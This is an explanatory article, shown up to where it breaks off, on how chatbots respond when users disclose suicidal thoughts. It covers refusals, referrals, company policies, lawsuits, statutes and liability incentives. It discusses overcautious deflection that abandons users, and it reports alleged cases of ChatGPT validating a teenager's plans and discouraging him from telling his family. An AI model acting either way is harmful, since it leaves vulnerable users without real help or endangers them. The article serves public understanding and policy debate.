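# When safety refusals cause harm by abandoning a vulnerable user

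## What a chatbot can do when a user discloses suicidal thoughts

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are offered as general assistants for writing, study and work, but people also tell them about suicidal thoughts. Common safeguards include refusing to discuss the subject, giving the number of a crisis line or ending the conversation. These keep dangerous information from the user and protect the company from blame. Some researchers argue that they can also do harm, because a person who has just disclosed something painful may take the reply as a rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls this harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and presents it as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

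### Five replies to one message

In a hypothetical case, a woman is using a chatbot late one evening to write a letter to her landlord. Halfway through, she types that she no longer sees the point of being alive, that nobody knows she feels this way, and that she would like to talk about it.

The chatbot might refuse, meaning that it declines what the user asked for. If it says plainly that it cannot discuss the subject, this is a hard refusal. A soft refusal changes the subject or redirects the user, for example by going back to the landlord's letter or suggesting a breathing exercise.

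A chatbot can also reply with only a sentence of sympathy and the number of a crisis line. A recommendation to contact a crisis line, a clinician, an emergency service or a trusted person is a crisis referral. Few people object to referrals themselves, but critics object when one replaces conversation about what the user disclosed. A scripted refusal or referral that replaces this conversation is a deflection. Ni and Yang give typical wordings, including a bare statement that the chatbot can't continue and an instruction to call 988, the US crisis line.

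Some products can go further and lock the chat so the user cannot continue it, which is called conversation termination. The woman may still be able to open a new chat, but she would have to start again, and she may not want to.

A chatbot can also leave a user alone with suicidal thoughts without refusing her anything. If it sympathises for an hour but never asks whether she is in danger or mentions anyone else who could help, the conversation ends with no other person aware of her state, and the chatbot will not ring her the next day.

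Staying engaged safely means continuing to talk with the user, asking about their safety and working towards human support, while withholding dangerous help. Here the chatbot would respond to what the woman wrote and ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself and whether she is safe tonight. It would give her the crisis line, then ask whom she could tell, what has stopped her so far and whether she would like help wording the message. If she asked for information she could use to hurt herself, it would decline and keep talking. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar standard in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* after surveying 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and interviewing 16 experts. They define a responsible intervention as one that makes the user readier to take a positive action and de-escalates any intended negative one.

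The deflection and the safe conversation both include the crisis line, so anyone who judges replies by looking for the phone number will score them the same.

### Levels of suicidal ideation

The right reply to the woman depends partly on what she meant. Thoughts of suicide, which clinicians call suicidal ideation, can be passive or active. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead or not to wake up. Active ideation, in which the person thinks of killing themselves, is more dangerous. The danger rises further if they intend to act, and further still if they have worked out a plan. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of clinical screening questions, follows roughly this order.

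A clinician who hears a passive wish to die will usually ask how often the thought comes, how long it lasts, and whether it ever turns into a thought of suicide. The clinician then addresses the underlying problem, such as depression, debt or grief, and sets a date for the next meeting. Sending every such patient to an emergency department would overwhelm it and might teach some patients to keep quiet next time.

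Patients with active thoughts but no intent need a more structured response, usually a safety plan. This is a short personal guide that lists their warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. If a patient has intent or a plan, someone stays with them and the clinician immediately arranges an emergency assessment, sometimes against the patient's wishes. These levels help the clinician choose the next step, but they don't predict very well who will attempt suicide. The clinician asks again because a patient can move between levels within hours.

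Taken literally, the woman's message is passive, but she could be holding back something worse, since some people test a listener before saying more. A chatbot can find out only by asking, so it can't assess her risk if its reply ends the conversation. But it may ask the right question and still misjudge the answer, because it has only the text, while a clinician can also see a face, read a file and call a relative.

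### Where a reply comes from

Several parts of the company's system may have shaped the text a user reads, but the user sees a single stream and assumes it all comes from the chatbot.

A chatbot's response to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts starts with written policy. OpenAI publishes a document on model behaviour, the Model Spec, and also uses detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, that describe ideal and undesired replies. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that more than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating the safety of replies and giving advice. Those who scored replies agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time, so the written target is a matter of judgement on which qualified people differ.

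A model learns how to respond from example answers and, in reinforcement learning, from a reward, a score for its outputs that it learns to raise. Anthropic explained in December 2025 that it bases its idea of an appropriate answer on feedback from real people about how Claude should act and on data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts also advise on sensitive conversations.

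The company then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation begins. Its effect can be large. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company reports on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran over many messages. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of them without a system prompt and in 94% with the one that Anthropic uses on its own site, Claude.ai. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points, but the two ranges do not overlap. Other firms can build the same model into their own apps, and Anthropic urges them to add comparable safeguards. A firm that adds none may be giving its users something closer to the lower figure. (Anthropic has since released a successor, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

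Classifiers, smaller AI models that scan conversations for signs of risk, run alongside the main model. The company that makes the product decides what happens when a classifier flags a conversation. Claude.ai shows a banner with crisis resources. ChatGPT's classifiers can block an answer that goes against the model's safety training, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Axios, in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), reported that OpenAI was also starting to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

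Suppose the woman with the landlord's letter is using a product with all of these parts. A classifier flags her message, and a helpline banner appears. A different model writes the next reply, perhaps in a cooler tone, and a second classifier may block that reply before she can read it. To her, the chatbot that was helping a minute ago has become formal, and the obvious explanation is that she said something wrong.

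Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page, says the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". Few people will have read the page before they need it. Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot should tell the user that the limits come from its design, not from the user's conduct. This is sensible, but it works only if the chatbot has some record of what the other parts of the system did.

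The right fix for a bad reply also depends on which part of the system produced it. If a blocking classifier caused the deflection, further training of the main model won't fix it. Complaints and screenshots seldom show which part was responsible.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they do

OpenAI's August 2025 statement is now mostly of historical interest, though later features build on it. It said that since early 2023 OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. The models were meant to refer users who expressed suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain, or an international directory. The company also described "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a general answer where the details could be dangerous.

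In the same statement, OpenAI admitted two weaknesses. Its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A model might correctly point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. Classifiers also sometimes underrated the severity of content and let it through. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy.

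OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, available by May 2026, that lets an adult user nominate a friend, relative or carer, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. An earlier feature alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. One complaint about hotline numbers is that they leave every further step to the person in distress. Trusted Contact addresses this, but it works only if the user has set it up beforehand and has somebody to name, and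 the woman in the example has told nobody.

ChatGPT still refuses requests for suicide or self-harm instructions. OpenAI says it trains the model to redirect such requests towards safer responses and to show local crisis resources.

Anthropic publishes more of its instructions. Its protocol on suicide and self-harm commits Claude to remaining supportive while encouraging contact with other people. Anthropic's clinical reason is that reducing isolation and helping people feel heard can stabilise a crisis. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the current wording for the model. If a user in distress asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude is to withhold it and address the distress. If a user describes a bad experience with a crisis service, Claude is to acknowledge it without suggesting that all future help will go the same way, and to keep offering resources.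 It must make no promises about whether a helpline will keep a call confidential or involve the authorities.

Clinicians making a safety plan normally ask which means the patient has thought about. Claude, however, may not name any specific method when it discusses a safety plan, even to tell the user what to put out of reach, because Anthropic worries that the mention could act as a trigger. Claude can still talk in general terms about making the home safer, but a human helper would have to cover the specifics.

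The same prompt, however, also contains a general instruction for Claude to say less and give shorter replies if a conversation feels risky or "off". Anthropic did not write this specifically for suicidal users, and it asks for consistent care throughout a conversation in the section on wellbeing. But a model that applied the general rule to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts would reply tersely.

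Older rules in Claude's system prompt may have had a similar effect. The software developer Simon Willison published an AI-generated comparison of the system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). According to that comparison, Anthropic dropped rules that had told Claude not to thank people for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to talk. The rules were meant to discourage dependence on the chatbot, but they could have made Claude seem distant to a user in crisis.

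Anthropic's reviewers seem to want the model to ask about suicidal thoughts directly. In the system card, Anthropic says the newer model improved by more often asking users whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and by more often distinguishing such thoughts from urges to self-harm without suicidal intent. It faults the model for sometimes validating users' fears about seeking help.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, mainly as a precaution in case the model has welfare of its own. Anthropic directed Claude not to use it where users "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others", and that wording was still on the company's site in October 2026. It is harder to establish whether current models receive the same instruction, because the published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentions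 ending conversations. When Willison asked the model about it, it replied that the rules sit in a separate block that Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic's stated exclusion covers only imminent risk, so a user with passive ideation who becomes abusive could fall outside it.

Google puts more emphasis on the interface. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "Help is available" module that Gemini shows when a user may need mental health information. When a conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, a simpler panel lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch, and the option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. Google says it designs Gemini's replies to encourage people to seek help and to avoid validating urges to self-harm, but it gives much less detail than Anthropic about what Gemini should say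 while the panel is showing. Because referrals depend on hotlines having people to answer, Google has also promised $30 million over three years to crisis lines around the world.

Ni and Yang write that all three companies use refusal protocols that "terminate dialogue" and redirect users to crisis resources. The companies' own descriptions support only the redirection. All three say they withhold dangerous information and offer a referral, partly because some laws now require one from certain chatbots, but none says it locks the chat when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. However, stated policy is weak evidence of what users experience. A blocked answer followed by a helpline number can feel like the end of a conversation even if the user can still type.

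### How many users this concerns

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million at the time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people a week. In its May 2026 announcement of Trusted Contact, OpenAI called serious cases rare and gave no new estimate.

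The figure covers only the severe end of the range. For milder or less explicit signs, OpenAI counts messages instead of people, and estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. It has not said how many users that represents. Everyone who expresses a plan also counts as expressing suicidal thoughts, so the number of users who disclose such thoughts at any level is at least the 1.2 million and probably higher. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

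Detection is also error-prone because messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts are rare. The following example uses invented error rates. If 0.05% of a million messages show such signs, a classifier that catches 90% of those 500 messages finds 450. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

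The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does next. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable for Claude's banner, which users can dismiss and which then does not reappear for about two hours. The same reasoning would be a poor basis for blocking answers or locking chats, because those measures would also affect a novelist writing a difficult scene or a friend asking how to help.

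## The case for referring the user and limiting the conversation

The argument for a short reply and a quick referral starts from the fact that a chatbot cannot go to the user or check on her. If the woman with the landlord's letter had told a friend, the friend could have come over and stayed the night. If she stops typing, a chatbot cannot tell whether she has gone to bed or is in danger.

It also cannot send anyone to her. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess the risk and can get them into care. There may be little time. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whom the psychiatrist Allen Frances interviewed for *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), describes an acute crisis as a kind of tunnel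 vision. The person looks only for a way to stop the pain and does not realise that the urge will probably weaken within days or even hours. Whiteside therefore wants chatbots to act as bridges to other people and not as therapists. If the emergency is short, an hour spent talking to a machine is an hour in which nobody who could intervene knows about it. (One could also argue the opposite, that a conversation which outlasts a brief crisis has done its work.)

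A licensed psychologist treating a suicidal patient has to assess the risk and keep records, may have to break confidentiality, and can lose their licence for handling the case badly. No licensed person is responsible for what a chatbot tells a particular user. If the chatbot behaves like a therapist, the user still lacks the protections that come with therapy.

A single bad reply can contribute to a death, and with so many users, even a very low error rate produces many bad replies. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of them received a reply that made an attempt more likely, that would be 120 people every week. A fixed message with a phone number is very unlikely to encourage an attempt. Developers can also check it before release, whereas they cannot check every conversation a model might have. OpenAI has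 admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### A user who told only a chatbot

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR, neither her parents nor her best friend knew how much pain she was in, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been acting as a therapist called Harry. The chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she called. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people.

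People sometimes disclose suicidal thoughts because they can no longer bear to be alone with them. A chatbot that listens well and is always available may relieve just enough of that pressure that they tell nobody else, which is a serious objection to any such chatbot. A friend who heard the same things would probably have been frightened and called someone.

Still, nobody can know what Rottenberg would have done without ChatGPT. She was already hiding her thoughts from her therapist, so she might have told no one. A chatbot that deflected her first disclosure would not have informed the therapist either. The therapist was the obvious person to refer her to, but a standard hotline message does not mention a user's existing therapist.

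Supporters of early referral disagree about how much conversation to allow. In September 2025, a group of clinicians asked in an open letter that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal disclosure by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, and by directing the user to a trusted person and 988. Whiteside would have the chatbot first gauge the urgency, then offer to connect the user to 988 and share some calming steps during the call. For a few minutes, at least, this is close to safely continuing the conversation. Clinicians may be more comfortable with limits than users are. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey in which professionals rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than users did, at 4.07 versus 3.64 on a seven-point scale.

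### Negligence, and the risk of offering care

The legal argument for deflection draws on American negligence law, under which a person who sues must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

People and companies generally have to take reasonable care that their own conduct does not injure others, but they have no general duty to rescue someone they did not endanger. If a chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide, a lawyer can present the reply as the company's own conduct. If the chatbot only gives the user a phone number and the user dies, the company looks more like a bystander.

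Starting to help someone can create a legal duty that did not exist before. Under a long-standing rule, a person who takes on a service that another needs for their safety must perform it with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger or if the other person is harmed by relying on them. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, for example, reviewers decide whether to alert a friend. A user who relied on the feature, and whose case sat unread for a day, would have a better claim than the user of a product that never offered such a service.

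It is uncertain how far this extends beyond clinicians. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to professional care. It was concerned that such a duty would harm counselling in general and deter people who needed it from seeking it. A chatbot company could cite the case in its defence. Plaintiffs would reply that a chatbot, unlike a pastor, is a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users, and that they object to what it wrote as well as to the missing referral.

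Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Causation is harder to prove, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the defendant had custody of the person, and plaintiffs try to extend them by showing that the company could foresee the danger.

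This gives a company reason to worry about its own classifiers. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best known of these suits, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine point out that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence (Raine and Raine, 2025, *First Amended Complaint*). Those flags could have triggered help, and they now serve as evidence that OpenAI had reason to know he was at risk. A company without such a record can plead ignorance. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that detects a crisis and continues the conversation is therefore more legally exposed than one that detects it and stops.

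Referrals also leave a record that a company can cite in its legal defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the Raines that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death. The Raines had already argued that such messages gave a false impression of safety while the conversation went on. Whatever a court decides, the referrals did not get Adam to somebody who could keep him safe.

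### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers it knew or could have known about.

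Plaintiffs have a stronger case under the comparison of dangers and benefits if they can point to a safer design that the company could have used. The Raines point to refusal. They note that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and argue that OpenAI could have blocked requests about suicide in the same way.

All of this depends on whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and services fall outside strict liability. Courts have split on the same question for social media. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a boy who died after using a companion chatbot, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the chatbot was a product for claims about specific design features.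 The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for publishing what their users post, but plaintiffs aim their claims at the company's design.

National Law Review adds that plaintiffs may struggle to tie a particular reply to a particular design decision, because developers do not program a model's outputs line by line. A written policy telling a chatbot to keep talking to suicidal users is itself a design decision and is easier to put before a jury, so a cautious company may prefer not to write one. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, also bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

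### The rule about staying in the conversation

Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it gave him dangerous information, validated his plans and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. They argue that this happened because OpenAI had changed its written guidance to tell ChatGPT to stay in the conversation instead of refusing.

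The documents they quote support part of this. In its July 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The self-harm category covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first Model Spec. It now instructed ChatGPT to give users room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and supply crisis resources, and said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI strengthened this instruction in a February 2025 revision. According to the Raines, the revision also moved self-harm from disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

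The later guidance required the model to stay in the conversation, but it is much less clear that the earlier guidance required it to leave. The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording concerns requests for harmful content, and a user who says they feel suicidal has not obviously made such a request. OpenAI dates its supportive approach to early 2023, more than a year before the Model Spec. The *First Amended Complaint* also acknowledges that the later guidance still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and not to encourage or enable self-harm. If the allegations about the conversations are true, ChatGPT violated those requirements while following the instruction not to quit.

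The two sides also give different motives. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* before the suit that the company trained ChatGPT not to cut off these conversations because users found it jarring. Both could be true, since a less jarring reply may also keep people using the product.

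The Raines do ask for automatic termination of conversations. Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the demand when they first sued in August 2025, and the amended complaint of that October still contains two versions of it. The formal list of remedies asks the court to require termination when suicide or self-harm *methods* are discussed, while an earlier paragraph asks for termination over "self-harm content" in general. The narrower version would let the woman with the landlord's letter keep talking, since she has mentioned no method, but the broader one might lock her out after her first disclosure. The family also wants refusals to discuss methods to be impossible for users to circumvent, and mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts.

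The Raines' case for terminating conversations is stronger than critics of deflection tend to acknowledge. OpenAI had a rule against enabling self-harm, but applying it took judgement that the model allegedly failed to show over thousands of messages. Locking the chat takes much less judgement. If OpenAI had locked it permanently at the first flagged message, the later replies could not have followed. But a lock still relies on detection, and by the Raines' own account, an image Adam uploaded on his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk. Unless the company locks the whole account, the user can also start a new chat, knowing which words to avoid.

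### The other lawsuits and where they stand

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of the cases. Of those, five involved wrongful death claims for people aged 16 to 48, and four relied on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness.

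By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His suit faults ChatGPT, among other things, for not ending the conversation or alerting emergency services after the boy expressed suicidal thoughts.

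In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man killing his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle the suits involving teenagers, including *Garcia*, so the May 2025 ruling in that case will not lead to a verdict.

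States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Eight more state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analysed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and their examples include failing to discourage suicide. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. This second charge is a problem for anyone designing a chatbot to respond warmly for good reasons, because it targets chatbots that seem to care.

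The Raines also argue that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence by using open-ended prompts and clinical empathy to change how Adam felt. Staying engaged safely relies on open questions and empathy too, so if a court accepted that theory without qualification, a careful supportive conversation could be unlawful even if it contained no dangerous information.

No plaintiff in these suits faults a chatbot merely for giving a hotline number and stopping there. When a chatbot has said something terrible, a bereaved family can find it in the transcript and their lawyer can quote it. But if the user closed the app after a polite deflection, the transcript is short and contains nothing obviously wrong, so the family may never think of suing.

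### What the statutes require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, governs companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, among others, but the definition is broad enough that it may cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include showing a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must also publish details of the protocol, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

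From July 2027, operators must also send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include the number of referral notices they issued and their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. It need not cover what users did after receiving a notice. The legislature presumably meant to prohibit harmful responses, but a cautious lawyer could read this requirement as a reason to have the chatbot say as little as possible.

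New York has required a similar protocol and referral from operators of AI companions since November 2025, and Washington and Oregon passed similar companion chatbot laws in 2026. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI, though licensed professionals may still use it for support tasks. A general assistant that isn't advertised as therapy may fall outside the ban, but it isn't always clear when a supportive conversation counts as therapy, and a company that wants to avoid any risk of breaking the law can tell its chatbot to change the subject.

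Neither California's statute nor New York's requires an operator to end the chat or specifies what the chatbot should do if the user declines the referral. If the woman read the notice and typed that she was not going to ring a stranger, the operator would have met the referral requirement whether the chatbot then asked her why, repeated the number or went back to the landlord's letter. The lawsuits give companies little encouragement to do more than the laws require.

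### The company's incentive in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how this could distort a company's choice. Suppose a company can have its chatbot either engage with suicidal users or deflect them. Engaging causes 4 serious harms through what the chatbot says and 10 through missed help, where a better response would have led the user to get help. Deflecting causes 1 serious harm through what the chatbot says and 18 through missed help. Courts and the public blame the company for 50% of the harms from the chatbot's words and 2% of the harms from missed help.

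The company can expect blame for 2.2 harms if it engages (half of the 4 and a fiftieth of the 10) and 0.86 if it deflects. Deflecting cuts the blame it can expect by more than half but raises total harm from 14 to 19.

| Reply (all numbers invented) | Harm from the chatbot's words | Harm from missed help | Total harm | Harms the company is blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 4 | 10 | 14 | 2.2 |
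| Deflecting | 1 | 18 | 19 | 0.86 |
| Engaging, with worse replies | 12 | 10 | 22 | 6.2 |

The bottom row changes only the number of harms that engaging causes through the chatbot's words, from 4 to 12. This raises the total for engaging to 22, so deflecting is now better for users as well. The company would deflect in either case, so showing that a company has a selfish reason to deflect does not show that deflecting is wrong. With these numbers, engaging is better for users only if the chatbot's words cause fewer than 9 harms. Finding out whether real chatbots meet that condition requires evidence about how they behave and how users respond, not an analysis of liability law.

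*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that some major chatbots avoid users in crisis to limit their developers' liability. The incentive is real, but the article is a commentary and offers no direct evidence, such as internal documents, of why companies chose their designs. Companies also have a commercial reason to prolong conversations, because they earn more from users who keep coming back, even as they have a legal reason to cut short the dangerous ones. Under both pressures, a chatbot could be warm and absorbing for months, then turn abruptly formal when the user mentions suicide.

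### Defensive practice among clinicians

Doctors face the same pressure, and some practise defensively, choosing a course mainly because it would be easier to defend in court. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) reports a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties such as surgery and obstetrics. Of these, 93% said they practised defensively, some by ordering unnecessary tests. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by avoiding patients with complex problems or patients who seemed likely to sue. The survey did not include psychiatrists, but avoiding the riskiest patients is close to what critics accuse chatbot companies of doing.

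The nearest equivalent in suicide care is the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide, often for a set period, or to contact the clinician first. The contract goes into the notes as a record that the clinician raised the subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the patient is safe. *Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota* (Kroll, 2000) found that 57% of the psychiatrists who responded used them, and that 41% of those users had had a patient die by suicide or make a serious attempt after agreeing to one. A contract therefore does not guarantee safety, though these figures do not show that contracts cause harm, since psychiatrists tend to use them with patients they are already worried about.

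Better evidence comes from a randomised trial. Bryan and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Crisis Response Planning vs. Contracts for Safety on Suicide Risk in U.S. Army Soldiers*, assigned 97 at-risk soldiers to either a contract for safety or a crisis response plan, which is much like a safety plan. Over six months, about 19% of those with a contract attempted suicide, compared with about 5% of those with a plan. Only a few soldiers attempted suicide, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Still, both groups discussed suicide with a clinician, and the soldiers who left with a plan they could use did better.

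A deflection, like the contract, documents that somebody addressed the risk. But a clinician who signs a contract with a patient remains that patient's clinician, and one who drops a patient mid-crisis without arranging other care can be sued for abandonment. Clinicians are therefore liable for leaving as well as for treating badly, which limits how defensively they can practise. Chatbot companies face no established equivalent, so their users have less protection.

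### Changing the liability rules

If the law encourages companies to deflect, legislators could change it. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect developers from some or all liability if they can show that their product follows agreed guidelines for crisis support. Good Samaritan laws similarly protect passers-by who give first aid. The article discloses that the group behind the proposal includes current and former employees of Microsoft, which has its own chatbot and would stand to benefit. That is a reason to examine the terms closely, but not to dismiss the idea.

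A safe harbour that is too generous would remove the pressure to make the conversations safe, as the invented numbers show. Suppose a company that follows the guidelines is blamed for only 10% of the harms from its chatbot's words, while companies that deflect stay under the old rule. In the original case, engaging now costs the company 0.6 and deflecting costs 0.86, so it engages, which is better for users. In the case with worse replies, engaging still costs 1.4, so the company deflects, which is again better for users. But if the blame is cut to 5%, engaging costs only 0.8 with the worse replies, so the company would engage even though this does more harm than deflecting.

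Legislators could instead hold companies responsible for more of the missed help. In the original example, companies would have to be responsible for about 19% of it, up from 2%, before engaging became cheaper. This is hard to achieve through lawsuits because a family would have to prove that a different reply would have led the user to get help and that the help would have worked. A regulator could address missed help without proving anything about an individual death, for example by requiring companies to test how their chatbots respond after a user declines a referral and to publish the results.

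A narrower safe harbour might also work. It could protect the decision to keep talking if the chatbot asked about safety and kept working towards human support. Companies would remain fully liable for giving dangerous information or encouraging suicide. Such a rule would allow the Raines' central allegations but rule out the claim that open questions and empathy amount to unlicensed therapy. Somebody would still have to write the standard and check compliance over whole conversations. Even the clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI did not always agree, so a standard that prescribed the ideal reply would be difficult to enforce. A standard that listed what a chatbot must never do, and the few things it must always attempt, would be more likely to be enforceable.

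## The case that refusing to engage abandons the user

Critics of deflection judge a reply partly by what the user does next. Suppose the woman with the landlord's letter gets a stock sentence and a phone number. She may conclude that telling someone doesn't help, and close the app without calling anyone. Critics would say the reply left her less safe than before, even though it contained nothing dangerous.

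### Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm

Ni and Yang define Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm as the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules make it suddenly break off an emotionally charged conversation, especially without a transition or a guided ending. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard and adds to whatever distress the user already had. Doctors call harm caused by treatment "iatrogenic".

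In this account, a user confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and begins to feel safe with it. Then a safeguard takes effect and the chatbot's tone changes without explanation. The user takes the change as rejection, or decides they said something shameful. Afterwards they trust the chatbot less and are less willing to look for help elsewhere, including from people.

There is reasonable evidence that users come to feel safe. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 44% of respondents had used a chatbot to vent during a crisis, and some said they had told it everything they felt. Ni and Yang's evidence for the sudden change of tone is mainly one anonymised post from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The user had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning about trauma and self-harm interrupted the conversation, and described the distress that followed.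 Ni and Yang also cite some unhappy remarks about refusals from another team's interviews. Tang and colleagues have since interviewed users who felt shamed by refusals, which gives the third step some direct support as well.

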